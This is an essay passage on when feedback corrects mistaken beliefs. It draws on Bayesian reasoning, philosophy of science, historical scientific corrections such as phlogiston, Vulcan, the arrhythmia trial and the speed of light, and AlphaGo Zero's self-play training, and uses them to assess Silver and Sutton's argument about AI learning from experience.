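- A report of consequences: an engineer who has used the alloy says whether the parts held.
- A formal checker: software verifies the calculations behind the recipe.
- A simulator: a program calculates how the alloy would behave, using equations that people have written.
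- Measurement: a laboratory makes the alloy and pulls a sample until it breaks.

Silver and Sutton call a signal grounded if it comes from the environment instead of from prejudgement. They include people's reports of consequences, such as whether someone enjoyed a cake or still has a headache, and measurements from a materials simulator. Including the simulator seems too generous. It can show consequences of its equations that nobody had worked out, but it can't show that the equations are wrong. An agent that practised in a simulator built on Newton's laws would never see those laws fail. Similarly, a proof checker can verify that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe the physical world.

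People's reports are also less reliable about causes than about experiences. A person knows whether a cake they ate was tasty, but not whether a headache that went away after they took a pill would have gone away anyway.

### Whether prejudgement sets a ceiling

Silver and Sutton write that relying on prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that its judges underrate. If a judge scores the better of two plans 5 out of 10 and the worse one 6, training moves the agent towards the worse plan, and more training moves it further.

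Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested how well experts can judge research ideas that nobody has tried. In an earlier study, experts had scored ideas for research on language technology, some written by researchers and others generated by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out. Reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing which ideas came from the AI. The table gives the average effectiveness scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

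| Source of the idea | Before anyone tried it | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human researchers | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The AI ideas' scores fell far more than the human ideas' scores, and the difference was statistically significant. A system trained on the first set of scores would have learned to produce more ideas like the AI's, whose advantage disappeared when people tried them. The gap between the final scores was not significant when each idea counted once, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better. The final scores were also opinions, although the reviewers had seen the results.

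People can sometimes recognise a good answer that they could not have found. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), mention a puzzle whose solution is one word connected with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find it quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" once they hear it. Similarly, chess grandmasters can see the point of an exceptional player's idea when someone leads them through it, even if they would have missed it themselves.

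Judges can train a system to give better answers than their own, as long as they can recognise which answers are better. The limit on this improvement is quite high for puzzles and much lower for research ideas, whose value may depend on results that nobody has yet.

### How far a result should change a belief

Bayes's rule, which the mammogram problem used earlier, also shows what feedback needs in order to correct a belief. Suppose a learner gives an old theory a probability of 95% and its only rival 5%. An experiment then produces a result that had a probability of 20% if the old theory is true and 80% if the rival is. The probability of the old theory falls to

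(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 83%.

Repeated results are easier to follow as odds, which compare the two probabilities directly:

new odds = old odds × P(result | old theory) / P(result | rival).

The odds start at 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, in favour of the old theory. Each result of this kind is four times as likely if the rival theory is true, so it divides the odds by four.

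| Results so far | Odds for the old theory | Probability of the old theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 4.75 to 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 1.19 to 1 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.30 to 1 | 23% |

A learner who starts out strongly convinced of a mistake can therefore give it up after three results. The calculation assumes the results are independent given either theory, so three readings from the same faulty instrument would count for little more than one.

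To correct a belief, feedback must come from a test that can distinguish the belief from a rival. The learner must be able to consider that rival, the feedback must depend on what is true, and the learner must update in response.

If both theories give a result the same probability, the fraction in the formula is 1, and the odds remain 19 to 1 however often the result occurs. Sometimes no test can distinguish between two theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Newton's mechanics makes exactly the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so nobody who accepts Newton's mechanics could find out by experiment which is true.

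Feedback can't raise the probability of a rival theory that starts at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Nor can it support a theory that nobody has thought of. The learner could set aside 5% for "something else", but without knowing what that is, it can't say how probable any result would be. Results that fit the old theory poorly can still prompt a search for a new one. For example, if the old theory gives each of three independent results a 20% chance, all three should occur together less than 1% of the time.

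The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that the evidence available to scientists has repeatedly supported later theories that they had not yet conceived, and that the same is probably true today. Other philosophers dispute his argument. Trial-and-error learning has the same problem, because training can't reward an idea that the model never tries. If a model would write the right idea once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts would have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

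A signal doesn't depend on the truth if the learner would get much the same signal whether its belief was right or wrong. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had frequent hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined these patients by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. His hunches kept coming true, but they would have come true whichever patients he picked. A judge who rewards flattering answers also gives a signal that doesn't depend on whether the answers are true.

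Signals that are only partly unreliable slow learning. Suppose that half of the laboratory's reports in the example above are coin tosses. The reported result then has a probability of 35% if the old theory is true and 65% if the rival is true, so it is less than twice as likely under the rival. The learner would need five such reports, instead of three, to bring the probability of the old theory below 50%.

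Even good feedback won't correct a belief unless the learner uses it. In the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Language models can fail to use feedback for a simpler reason. Silver and Sutton point out that little or no information typically carries over between conversations, so a model may accept a correction and then repeat the mistake in a later conversation.

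### Which assumption to blame

The example also assumed that each theory makes a definite prediction by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that theories in physics never do. To predict an observation, a physicist also needs assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and other parts of physics. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the result does not show which.

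Duhem's example was an experiment by the physicist Léon Foucault on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied the opposite. Scientists took Foucault's result to show that light is slower in water, and many concluded that the particle theory was wrong. Duhem replied that the fault might lie in Newton's assumptions about how water affects the particles. Even the claim about speed relied on further assumptions, because the experiment actually produced a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

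The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point to all knowledge, which is why philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine problem. He argued that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. In an extreme case, they could decide that they were hallucinating, or even give up a law of logic. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that saving a belief can be logically possible but unreasonable. This disagreement is hard to settle because Quine regarded standards of reasonableness as beliefs that people can revise too.

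Bayes's rule gives a partial answer. Suppose that a physicist gives the theory a 95% chance of being true and the instrument a 90% chance of working, independently of each other, and that the prediction comes true only if both are in order. If it fails, the probability of the theory falls to

(0.95 × 0.10) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.145 ≈ 66%,

while the probability that the instrument works falls to 31%. The physicist should suspect the instrument first and test it separately. If it turns out to work, the theory must be false. But this answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and an agent that learned them from its sources could inherit a mistaken habit of blaming the instrument.

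The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that the philosopher allowed scientists to keep a theory after a failed prediction and change another assumption, provided that the new assumption leads to new predictions that could turn out false. Astronomers followed this rule with Uranus, since they could work out where to look for the unseen planet. Popper called an assumption ad hoc if it makes no such predictions and only protects the theory. The villagers who explained every failed sacrifice by saying that the spirit was still angry would break his rule.

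Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague, thought scientists should judge a series of theories instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes his idea of a research programme, which has a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of assumptions that scientists adjust when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions turn out to be true. It is degenerating if they lead to no such predictions, or only to false ones.

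An agent that drops a theory after its first failed prediction will sometimes drop one it should have kept. Copernicus's theory, published in 1543, implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift against more distant ones as the Earth goes round the Sun. Astronomers did not measure this shift until 1838, because it was too small for earlier instruments.

Lakatos doesn't say exactly when to give up a research programme, because a degenerating one can recover. Popper's rule doesn't guarantee the right choice either. An unseen planet was also a testable explanation for Mercury's orbit, but it was wrong. An agent whose only feedback is that a long plan failed has the same problem, and would have to test parts of the plan separately to find the mistake.

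### Watching and intervening

An agent can often tell explanations apart more easily by changing something and seeing what follows than by only watching what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of children who play violent video games and also behave aggressively. The games could cause the aggression, aggressive children could prefer such games, or something else, such as parental neglect, could cause both. A shared cause like this is called a confounder.

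Suppose violent games have no effect on aggression. Of 1,000 children, 200 are neglected, and 80% of these play violent games, compared with 20% of the other 800. Whether or not they play, half of the neglected children are aggressive, as are 10% of the others.

There are then 320 players, of whom 160 are neglected and 96 are aggressive. Of the 680 children who don't play, 84 are aggressive. Someone who only watched would find aggression in 30% of players and 12% of non-players, and might well blame the games.

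Now suppose a researcher decides by coin toss which children play. Each group of 500 would contain about 100 neglected children, so if the games had no effect, about 18% of each group would be aggressive. If the games caused aggression, the rate would be higher among the players. The experiment can therefore distinguish between the two explanations, which predict the same pattern when the researcher only observes.

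Si and colleagues assigned research ideas to participants at random for a similar reason. If participants had chosen their own ideas, the best researchers might have picked the most promising ones, and the results would have mixed up the quality of the ideas with the skill of the researchers.

Watching can be enough if the observer knows what to look for. In the example, anyone who compared neglected children only with other neglected children would find the same rate of aggression in players and non-players. But the observer would first have to think of neglect, while assigning children by coin toss balances the groups on average even for causes nobody has thought of. Astronomers have had to rely mostly on watching because they can't move planets.

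These advantages come from the experiment, regardless of who runs it. A model that reads an accurate report of the coin-toss study has the same evidence as the researcher, so reports can be enough to correct errors that someone has already tested. An agent that can run its own experiments could also test questions that no one else has tested, which matters most for errors that everyone shares.

### When experience makes people reliable

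The article by Kahneman and Klein began as an attempt to settle a disagreement. Kahneman had long studied errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were excellent. They agreed that skilled intuition develops only when two conditions are met. The environment must be regular enough for people to predict what will happen from signs they can observe, and people must have enough opportunity to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

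Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. Researchers found that some could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. By asking about particular cases, the researchers identified signs that had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. This is good evidence for Silver and Sutton's view that experience can teach what the written record leaves out. However, the nurses also had access to that record, and they learned by caring for patients, not by running controlled experiments.

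Stock picking doesn't meet the condition of regularity. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information could reliably predict a rise in a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Traders get plenty of feedback, but it mostly reflects luck, which those who succeed can easily mistake for skill. An expert's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have learned anything from feedback.

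A person can be reliable at one task and not at another. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. An AI system that learned from the analyst's answers would need to treat the two kinds of judgement differently, even though the analyst might sound equally sure of both.

The conditions don't carry over exactly to machines, which can use regularities too weak for people to notice or apply consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with simple formulas or other mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. The rules were still often wrong, because the situations were hard to predict. Feedback like the physician's would also mislead a computer, which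 would have learned from his records that his hunches were excellent.

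## How accepted science was corrected

Premise 4 is that people overturned their old methods of thought by hypothesis, experiment and observation. Some famous corrections in science happened roughly as Silver and Sutton describe. In other cases, scientists already had the key observation but had explained it away, or had made careful measurements whose errors favored the result everyone expected.

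### Phlogiston

For most of the eighteenth century, chemists believed that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. The German physician Georg Ernst Stahl developed the theory in the early 1700s, and it explained many observations. Charcoal burns away almost completely, as if it were nearly pure phlogiston. A candle in a closed jar goes out, supposedly because the air can't absorb any more phlogiston. Many metals turn into a powder, or calx, when heated in air, and chemists could often recover the metal by heating the calx with charcoal, which according to the theory put the phlogiston back.

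But the calx is heavier than the metal, which is odd if the metal has lost something. The French physician Jean Rey had discussed this gain in 1630, so the main evidence against phlogiston was already in print when chemists adopted the theory. They had other ways to explain the gain, such as Robert Boyle's 1673 suggestion that particles of fire passed through the glass vessel and stuck to the metal.

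In 1774, the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier tested Boyle's idea by sealing tin in a glass vessel, weighing it and heating it until some of the tin became calx. If fire had entered through the glass, the sealed vessel should have become heavier, but its weight did not change. When he opened it, air rushed in, and the vessel gained about as much weight as the metal had. The metal must have taken something from the air inside.

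This ruled out Boyle's explanation, but a metal could still lose phlogiston while absorbing air, as some chemists now proposed. Mercury was harder for them to explain because its calx turns back into metal without any charcoal. In his *Elements of Chemistry* (1789), Lavoisier describes heating mercury in about 50 cubic inches of air for 12 days. The air shrank to 42 or 43 cubic inches, and a red calx formed. When he heated 45 grains of this calx more strongly, he got 41.5 grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of gas, in which a candle burned brilliantly. This gas, which Lavoisier named oxygen, was what the mercury had absorbed from the air.

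The English chemist Joseph Priestley had already made the same gas from the same calx. He called it "dephlogisticated air", and thought things burned well in it because it could absorb a lot of phlogiston. So two skilled experimenters saw the same thing and fitted it into rival theories. Lavoisier's advantage was that he required the weights before and after a reaction to balance. Defenders of phlogiston had trouble making them balance unless they gave phlogiston a negative weight, as a few of them did.

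Most leading chemists had given up phlogiston for Lavoisier's theory by the early 1790s, about 20 years after his first experiments on burning, but Priestley was still defending it in 1800. Lavoisier's system also contained mistakes. He listed heat as a chemical element and thought all acids contained oxygen, which later experiments showed to be false.

### Two unseen planets

By the 1840s, Uranus was clearly off the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. Some wondered whether gravity worked differently so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England assumed instead that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune from Berlin on his first night of searching, within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted. Planets stay close to a single line around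 the sky, so a random guess along that line would come this close only about once in 180 attempts. Astronomers accepted the new planet almost at once.

The point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun moves slowly forward, mostly because of the pull of the other planets. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that it was moving slightly faster than this pull could explain. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb later put the excess at 43 arcseconds per century, which is less than one degree in 8,000 years.

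Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier visited him, believed him and announced the discovery of a planet, which astronomers called Vulcan. Le Verrier's guess was reasonable, since the same method had succeeded 13 years earlier.

But Vulcan was much harder to rule out than Neptune had been to find. The Sun's glare would hide such a planet except during an eclipse or when it crossed the Sun's face, and a failed search might only mean that the planet was small. Two experienced observers reported seeing it during the eclipse of 1878. Photographs of later eclipses made a planet large enough to explain Mercury's orbit very unlikely. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested changing Newton's law instead. If gravity weakened with distance raised to the power of 2.00000016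 rather than 2, the law would match Mercury's orbit, but later work on the Moon's motion ruled this out.

Einstein's general relativity explained the excess in 1915, 56 years after Le Verrier reported it. According to the theory, the closest point moves forward on each orbit by an extra angle of

6πGM / [a(1 − ε²)c²],

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, a is the average of Mercury's greatest and least distances from the Sun, ε measures how elongated the orbit is, and c is the speed of light. This comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Einstein had no adjustable number with which to force the agreement.

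Repeated observation had counted against Vulcan, but it hadn't told anyone what to believe instead.

### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a much better example of the kind of correction Silver and Sutton mean. In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs reduced extra beats, so experts concluded that the drugs would prevent deaths.

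The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only the patients whose extra heartbeats decreased. They then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, Echt and colleagues reported that 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, accounted for 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

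The researchers had stopped this part of the trial in April 1989, and doctors soon prescribed the drugs much less often to such patients.

A doctor could hardly have discovered the harm from ordinary practice. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them, a difference that chance could easily hide. The feedback from each patient's heart tracing was quick and encouraging, because the extra beats had decreased. Doctors had reached the wrong answer by reasoning from what they already knew, and it took random assignment to expose the error.

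British researchers had already tested a similar drug, lorcainide, in 1980. Nine patients taking it died, compared with one taking a placebo. The researchers thought the difference was probably due to chance and didn't publish the results until 1993, so other doctors couldn't learn from this warning.

### Seeing what one expects

Experiments can also mislead the people who run them. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation he called N-rays. The idea was plausible because physicists had discovered X-rays and radioactivity less than a decade earlier. But observers detected N-rays by judging faint changes in brightness in a dark room. Jeng reports in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that about 100 scientists and doctors in France wrote some 300 papers on the rays between 1903 and 1906, while many other researchers could not see them.

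The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and described his check of N-rays in the journal *Nature*. In one demonstration, a prism was supposed to spread the rays out so that the experimenter could read off their positions. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the experimenter went on reporting the same positions. Real rays would not have landed in the same places without the prism, which suggested that the experimenter was imagining them. The check worked because the experimenter didn't know the prism was gone. Papers on N-rays still appeared for about two more years.

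Better instruments don't stop scientists from favouring the answer they expect. Jeng describes how, in 1915, Einstein and the Dutch physicist Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation. They expected 1 and found 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. Around the same time, the American physicist Samuel Barnett independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After he heard about Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4, moving away from good experimental feedback and towards the answer other physicists expected.

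### The charge of the electron

The most famous story of this kind concerns the American physicist Robert Millikan. He measured the electron's charge by watching tiny charged drops of oil move through air. To work out the charge, he needed the viscosity of air, which is its resistance to flow. The calculated charge depends on viscosity in two ways, through the drag on the drop and through the estimate of the drop's size, so that

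e ∝ η^(3/2),

where e is the charge and η is the viscosity. A viscosity that is 0.4% too low therefore makes the charge about 0.6% too low.

Millikan's value was too low by about that much. NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts* explains that physicists discovered the error in the 1930s using an independent method. They used X-rays to measure N, the number of atoms in a standard amount of a substance, and electrolysis to measure F, the charge needed to deposit that amount of a metal such as silver. Dividing F by N gives the charge of one electron. Physicists traced most of the difference between this result and Millikan's to a viscosity measurement by one of his students. With a corrected viscosity, Millikan's data gave the same charge as the new method.

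The physicist Richard Feynman told the story differently in a passage quoted in SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021). He said that each new value was a little higher than the last, until they settled at the right number. He said physicists looked for a reason to reject a value well above Millikan's, but checked less carefully when a value was close to Millikan's. The table shows some of the published values that SciPython collected, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs.

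| Year | Method | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 and 1917 (Millikan) | Oil drops | 1.592 |
| 1928 | X-rays | 1.592 |
| 1929 | X-rays | 1.599 |
| 1931 | X-rays | 1.603 |
| 1935 (three results) | X-rays | 1.602 to 1.603 |
| 1936 | Oil drops | 1.607 |
| 1936 | Oil drops | 1.585 |
| Current value | Fixed by definition | 1.602 |

These values don't show the slow climb that Feynman described. Only one value, from 1929, falls in between, and by 1931 the X-ray results had reached the modern figure. Feynman could still be right that expectation influenced some physicists, because the 1928 result is suspiciously close to Millikan's and the list wouldn't include any results that physicists decided not to publish. But the delay also has a simpler explanation. APS Physics quotes the historian Gerald Holton as saying that other experiments didn't improve on Millikan's result for about a decade.

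Historians have also argued about whether Millikan chose his drops unfairly. Jeng writes that Millikan discarded a few because their charges were too far from the value he believed in, while Ashworth, in *Robert Millikan*, says that later historians largely cleared him. The choice of drops was not the main source of the error, since correcting the viscosity of air made his value agree with later measurements.

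### A wrong value that everyone agreed on

Measurements of the speed of light are a better example of what Feynman had in mind. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes how those made in the 1930s agreed closely with one another but were all too low.

| Year published | Method | Speed (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Electronic timing of light | 299,771 ± 15 |
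| 1940 | Electronic timing of light | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Electronic timing of light | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1947 | Radio waves in a metal cylinder | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Electronic timing of light | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

The physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the earlier measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s in 1942. The accepted value today is just over 299,792 km/s, about four of his error bars higher. In 1957, Birge counted eight results, from six investigators using four methods, that agreed about twice as well as their error bars implied. Agreement between different methods is usually good evidence, because each method has its own flaws. But Birge suspected that investigators had kept looking for flaws until their results came close to the accepted value, and then stopped.

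Isaac suggests that Birge himself helped create the agreement. Birge calculated the ±6 error for the 1935 result after separating good observations from bad ones. If he had used the spread of all the data, the error would have been about ±13, and the modern value would not have looked so surprising.

Radar engineers helped to expose the mistake. In the Second World War, a British system called Oboe guided bombers by timing radar signals between the aircraft and two ground stations. Its engineers needed the speed of light to convert those times into distances, and they found that the official value gave systematic errors. At 400 km, that value would have made an aircraft seem about 22 metres too close. Raising it to 299,787.6 km/s removed most of the discrepancy.

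Carl Aslakson later ran into the same problem when he adapted an American radar system for surveying. He compared radar distances with distances measured on the ground and checked his equipment and calculations for faults. As a last resort, he calculated what speed of light would make the distances agree, and got 299,792.4 km/s.

This supports Silver and Sutton's view that acting in the world can reveal mistakes that experts share. The engineers weren't testing a theory of light, and they couldn't make the aircraft's position agree with the textbooks.

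### How far to trust the error bars

*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. A summary on the blog Overcoming Bias gives some of the figures. For 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% of the true values, as judged by later measurements, fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. In seven other sets of estimates, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

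The problem extends beyond old physics. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. The usual bell curve implies that disagreements of five standard errors occur about once in 1.7 million comparisons. In the worst cases, they occurred about once in 17, or 100,000 times as often.

Scientists don't automatically get better at judging their own uncertainty as they gain experience. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) found that successive measurements of how long a neutron survives outside an atom came closer to the true value, but their errors did not shrink relative to the stated error bars. An agent that learned from published results and took the error bars literally would therefore often change its mind too much after a single experiment.

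One remedy is to hide the result from researchers until they finish the analysis. Jeng describes how a group led by the physicist William Fairbank searched for free quarks, particles with a third or two-thirds of an electron's charge. The group measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and 0.328, close to what quark theory predicted. The researchers then added a secret random number to the data, redid the calculations and removed the number only at the end. The new results, 0.189 and 0.253, matched neither quark theory nor any other major theory.

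### Corrections made largely by argument

Some corrections required little new evidence. Followers of Aristotle held that heavier bodies fall faster, which seems to fit everyday experience, since a stone falls faster than a leaf. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo imagined a large stone that falls at a speed of 8 and a small one that falls at 4. By this rule, if someone ties them together, the small stone should slow the large one, so the pair should fall at less than 8. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so it should also fall at more than 8. Galileo concluded that how fast a body falls does not depend on its weight, apart from the effects of the air.

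The contradiction comes from combining two assumptions, that heavier things fall faster and that a slower body holds back a faster one tied to it. A follower of Aristotle could have kept the first and given up the second. The argument also leaves open whether different materials fall at different speeds. If lead fell faster than wood in a vacuum, a lead ball tied to a wooden one could fall at a speed in between without contradiction.

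Only measurement could settle that question. Zahavy (2026) notes in *LLMs can't jump* that Newton used pendulums to check, to about one part in a thousand, that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The physicist Loránd Eötvös later improved the precision to one part in a billion. Galileo also experimented, by rolling balls down ramps. But anyone in the previous 2,000 years could have dropped two stones of different weights from a tower. People had seen plenty of falling bodies, but Galileo's argument gave them a clear reason to re-examine the accepted rule.

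Reasoning can also correct a mistaken account of an experiment's result. In 1859, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell treated a gas as a collection of tiny colliding balls and calculated that its viscosity should not depend on its density. His colleague George Stokes told him that pendulum experiments had shown otherwise. Jeng recounts that Maxwell continued anyway, and later showed by experiment that viscosity stays constant over a wide range of densities. Stokes then discovered that his own analysis of the pendulum experiments had assumed that viscosity falls with density, which is what it was supposed to prove.

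Einstein set out to replace Newton's theory of gravity mainly because it didn't fit with the rest of physics. Newton's gravity acts instantly across empty space, whereas in the newer theory of electricity and magnetism, influences travel through fields at a finite speed. In 1907, Einstein realised that acceleration feels just like gravity, and he made this a starting point for general relativity.

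Zahavy describes the years that followed as mostly a struggle with mathematics. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein spent two years on a worse version. By the summer of 1915, he knew that it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and couldn't handle rotation properly. He went back to his earlier approach and had the final equations by late November.

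Zahavy's claim that no error in the data drove this work seems a little too strong, since by his own account Mercury was one of the reasons Einstein gave up the 1913 version. But Einstein relied on measurements that astronomers had made long before, and on the old finding that all bodies fall alike, so he did not need to observe Mercury himself. This fits the loose reading of premise 5.

Other physicists wanted a new test before they accepted general relativity. The theory implied that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the figure physicists derived from Newton's theory. The British expeditions to the 1919 eclipse measured about 1.98 arcseconds in Brazil and 1.61 on an island off Africa. Both results were closer to Einstein's prediction, although the measurements were difficult and the island measurement had a large margin of error.

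### Whether experiment ended animism

Animism and belief in God, Silver and Sutton's two oldest examples, fit premise 4 much less well. No single experiment overturned either, and billions of people, including some working scientists, still hold such beliefs. Experiments can test a specific claim, such as that praying for patients speeds their recovery, but the general idea that a spirit or a god lies behind events is much harder to test because almost any event is compatible with it.

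Scientists' explanations of particular things did change, and this began long before modern experiments. Around 400 BC, the Greek medical text *On the Sacred Disease* argued that epilepsy was no more divine than other illnesses, because it seemed to affect only people of a certain constitution, whereas a god should have been able to strike anyone. The text replaced the religious explanation with a natural one, that phlegm blocked the flow of air through the veins, but this was also wrong.

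Sometimes calculation was enough to remove the need for a religious explanation. Newton thought God might occasionally have to correct the planets' orbits, because the planets' pull on one another would slowly disturb them. In the 1780s, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a worrying drift in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn. Using existing observations and better mathematics, he showed that Newton's law of gravity explained the drift as part of a cycle lasting about 900 years.

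In other cases, experiments did matter. Many people had seen lightning as a sign of God's anger. In 1752, French researchers followed a proposal by Benjamin Franklin and used a tall iron rod to draw sparks from a thundercloud, which showed that lightning was electrical. A believer could still say that God sent the electricity, but people could now protect a building with a grounded metal rod.

Religious thinking and experiment existed side by side, though Silver and Sutton's timeline also suggests that people moved from one to the other. About 1,000 years ago, when Silver and Sutton's imagined agent would have reasoned in theistic terms, the Muslim scholar Ibn al-Haytham was using dark rooms and controlled light sources to study vision.

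### What else correction required

Silver and Sutton are right that people sometimes need new contact with the world. No one could have worked out from the textbooks of 1985 how many people would die in the heart-drug trial. But such contact alone can't explain why science progressed when it did, because people were already dealing with weather, disease and rivers every day 5,000 years ago.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that theory and practice began to strengthen each other only in the eighteenth century. Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, tested this with about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. A language model estimated how new each work was and how much it drew on other fields. In the early seventeenth century, scientific and technical works that drew on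 each other's fields were no more innovative than other works and may have been less innovative. From around 1740, they tended to be more innovative.

Koschnick also found that precise measurement helped theory improve practical work, while Newtonian mechanics and the scientific method helped practical knowledge improve theory. Fellows of the Royal Society and authors with a university education were more likely to use ideas from other fields. These are correlations based mostly on titles, so they don't prove what caused the change. They suggest that people learned more from contact with the world once they had better instruments and methods, and other people to learn from.

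Lavoisier needed accurate scales, and the physicists who corrected Millikan needed X-rays. Astronomers had evidence against Newton's account of Mercury for decades before they had a good rival theory to explain it. Blondlot and others who believed in N-rays ran experiments too, but it took a visitor to expose their mistake. An agent with its own laboratory could repeat that mistake if nobody else checked its work.

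People can sometimes correct accepted science using evidence that others collected. While Aslakson was working on his radar distances, Mary Jane Camplair of the US Army Map Service independently analysed the same discrepancy. She compared the radar distances with distances from maps and calculated the factor that would bring them into agreement. Her result implied a speed of light of 299,792.3 km/s, within 0.2 km/s of the value accepted today.

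## What changes when models are trained on outcomes

The error in the speed of light lasted for most of a decade, whereas a program can play a game of Go against itself in a couple of minutes and get the result immediately. This fast feedback let researchers use Go to compare learning from people with learning from results years before they could do so with language models.

### Go without human games

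In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) built two neural networks of the same design. They trained one to predict the moves of human amateurs on an online Go server. The other, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only from games against itself.

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network's own estimates of which moves were promising and who was winning. This search usually found stronger moves than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to lower the penalty

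(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where z is 1 if the player went on to win and −1 if it lost, v is the network's prediction of z, π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave to that move. (A further small term keeps the network's numbers from growing too large.)

The second part is the same cross-entropy that language models minimise in pretraining. The network trained on human moves used almost the same formula, with a person's move in place of the search's. Both networks therefore learned by copying, but AlphaGo Zero copied an improved version of its own play, and the results of its games kept correcting its estimates of which positions were good.

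The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves in professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. But AlphaGo Zero played much better, and within the first 24 hours it beat the human-trained network, which had the same architecture. In the paper's table, AlphaGo Zero also had the lower error in predicting who would win professional games (0.177 against 0.207), although this contradicts the paper's text.

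The twin had copied amateurs, so its defeat doesn't show how well a model could play by imitating the best players. AlphaGo Master is a stronger comparison. It used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat leading professionals 60–0, so starting from human data didn't limit it to human level. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master by 89 games to 11. This fits Sutton's view that starting from human knowledge is worse in the long run. But Master also used features of the game that people had chosen by hand, so the match doesn't prove that the human games were why it lost.

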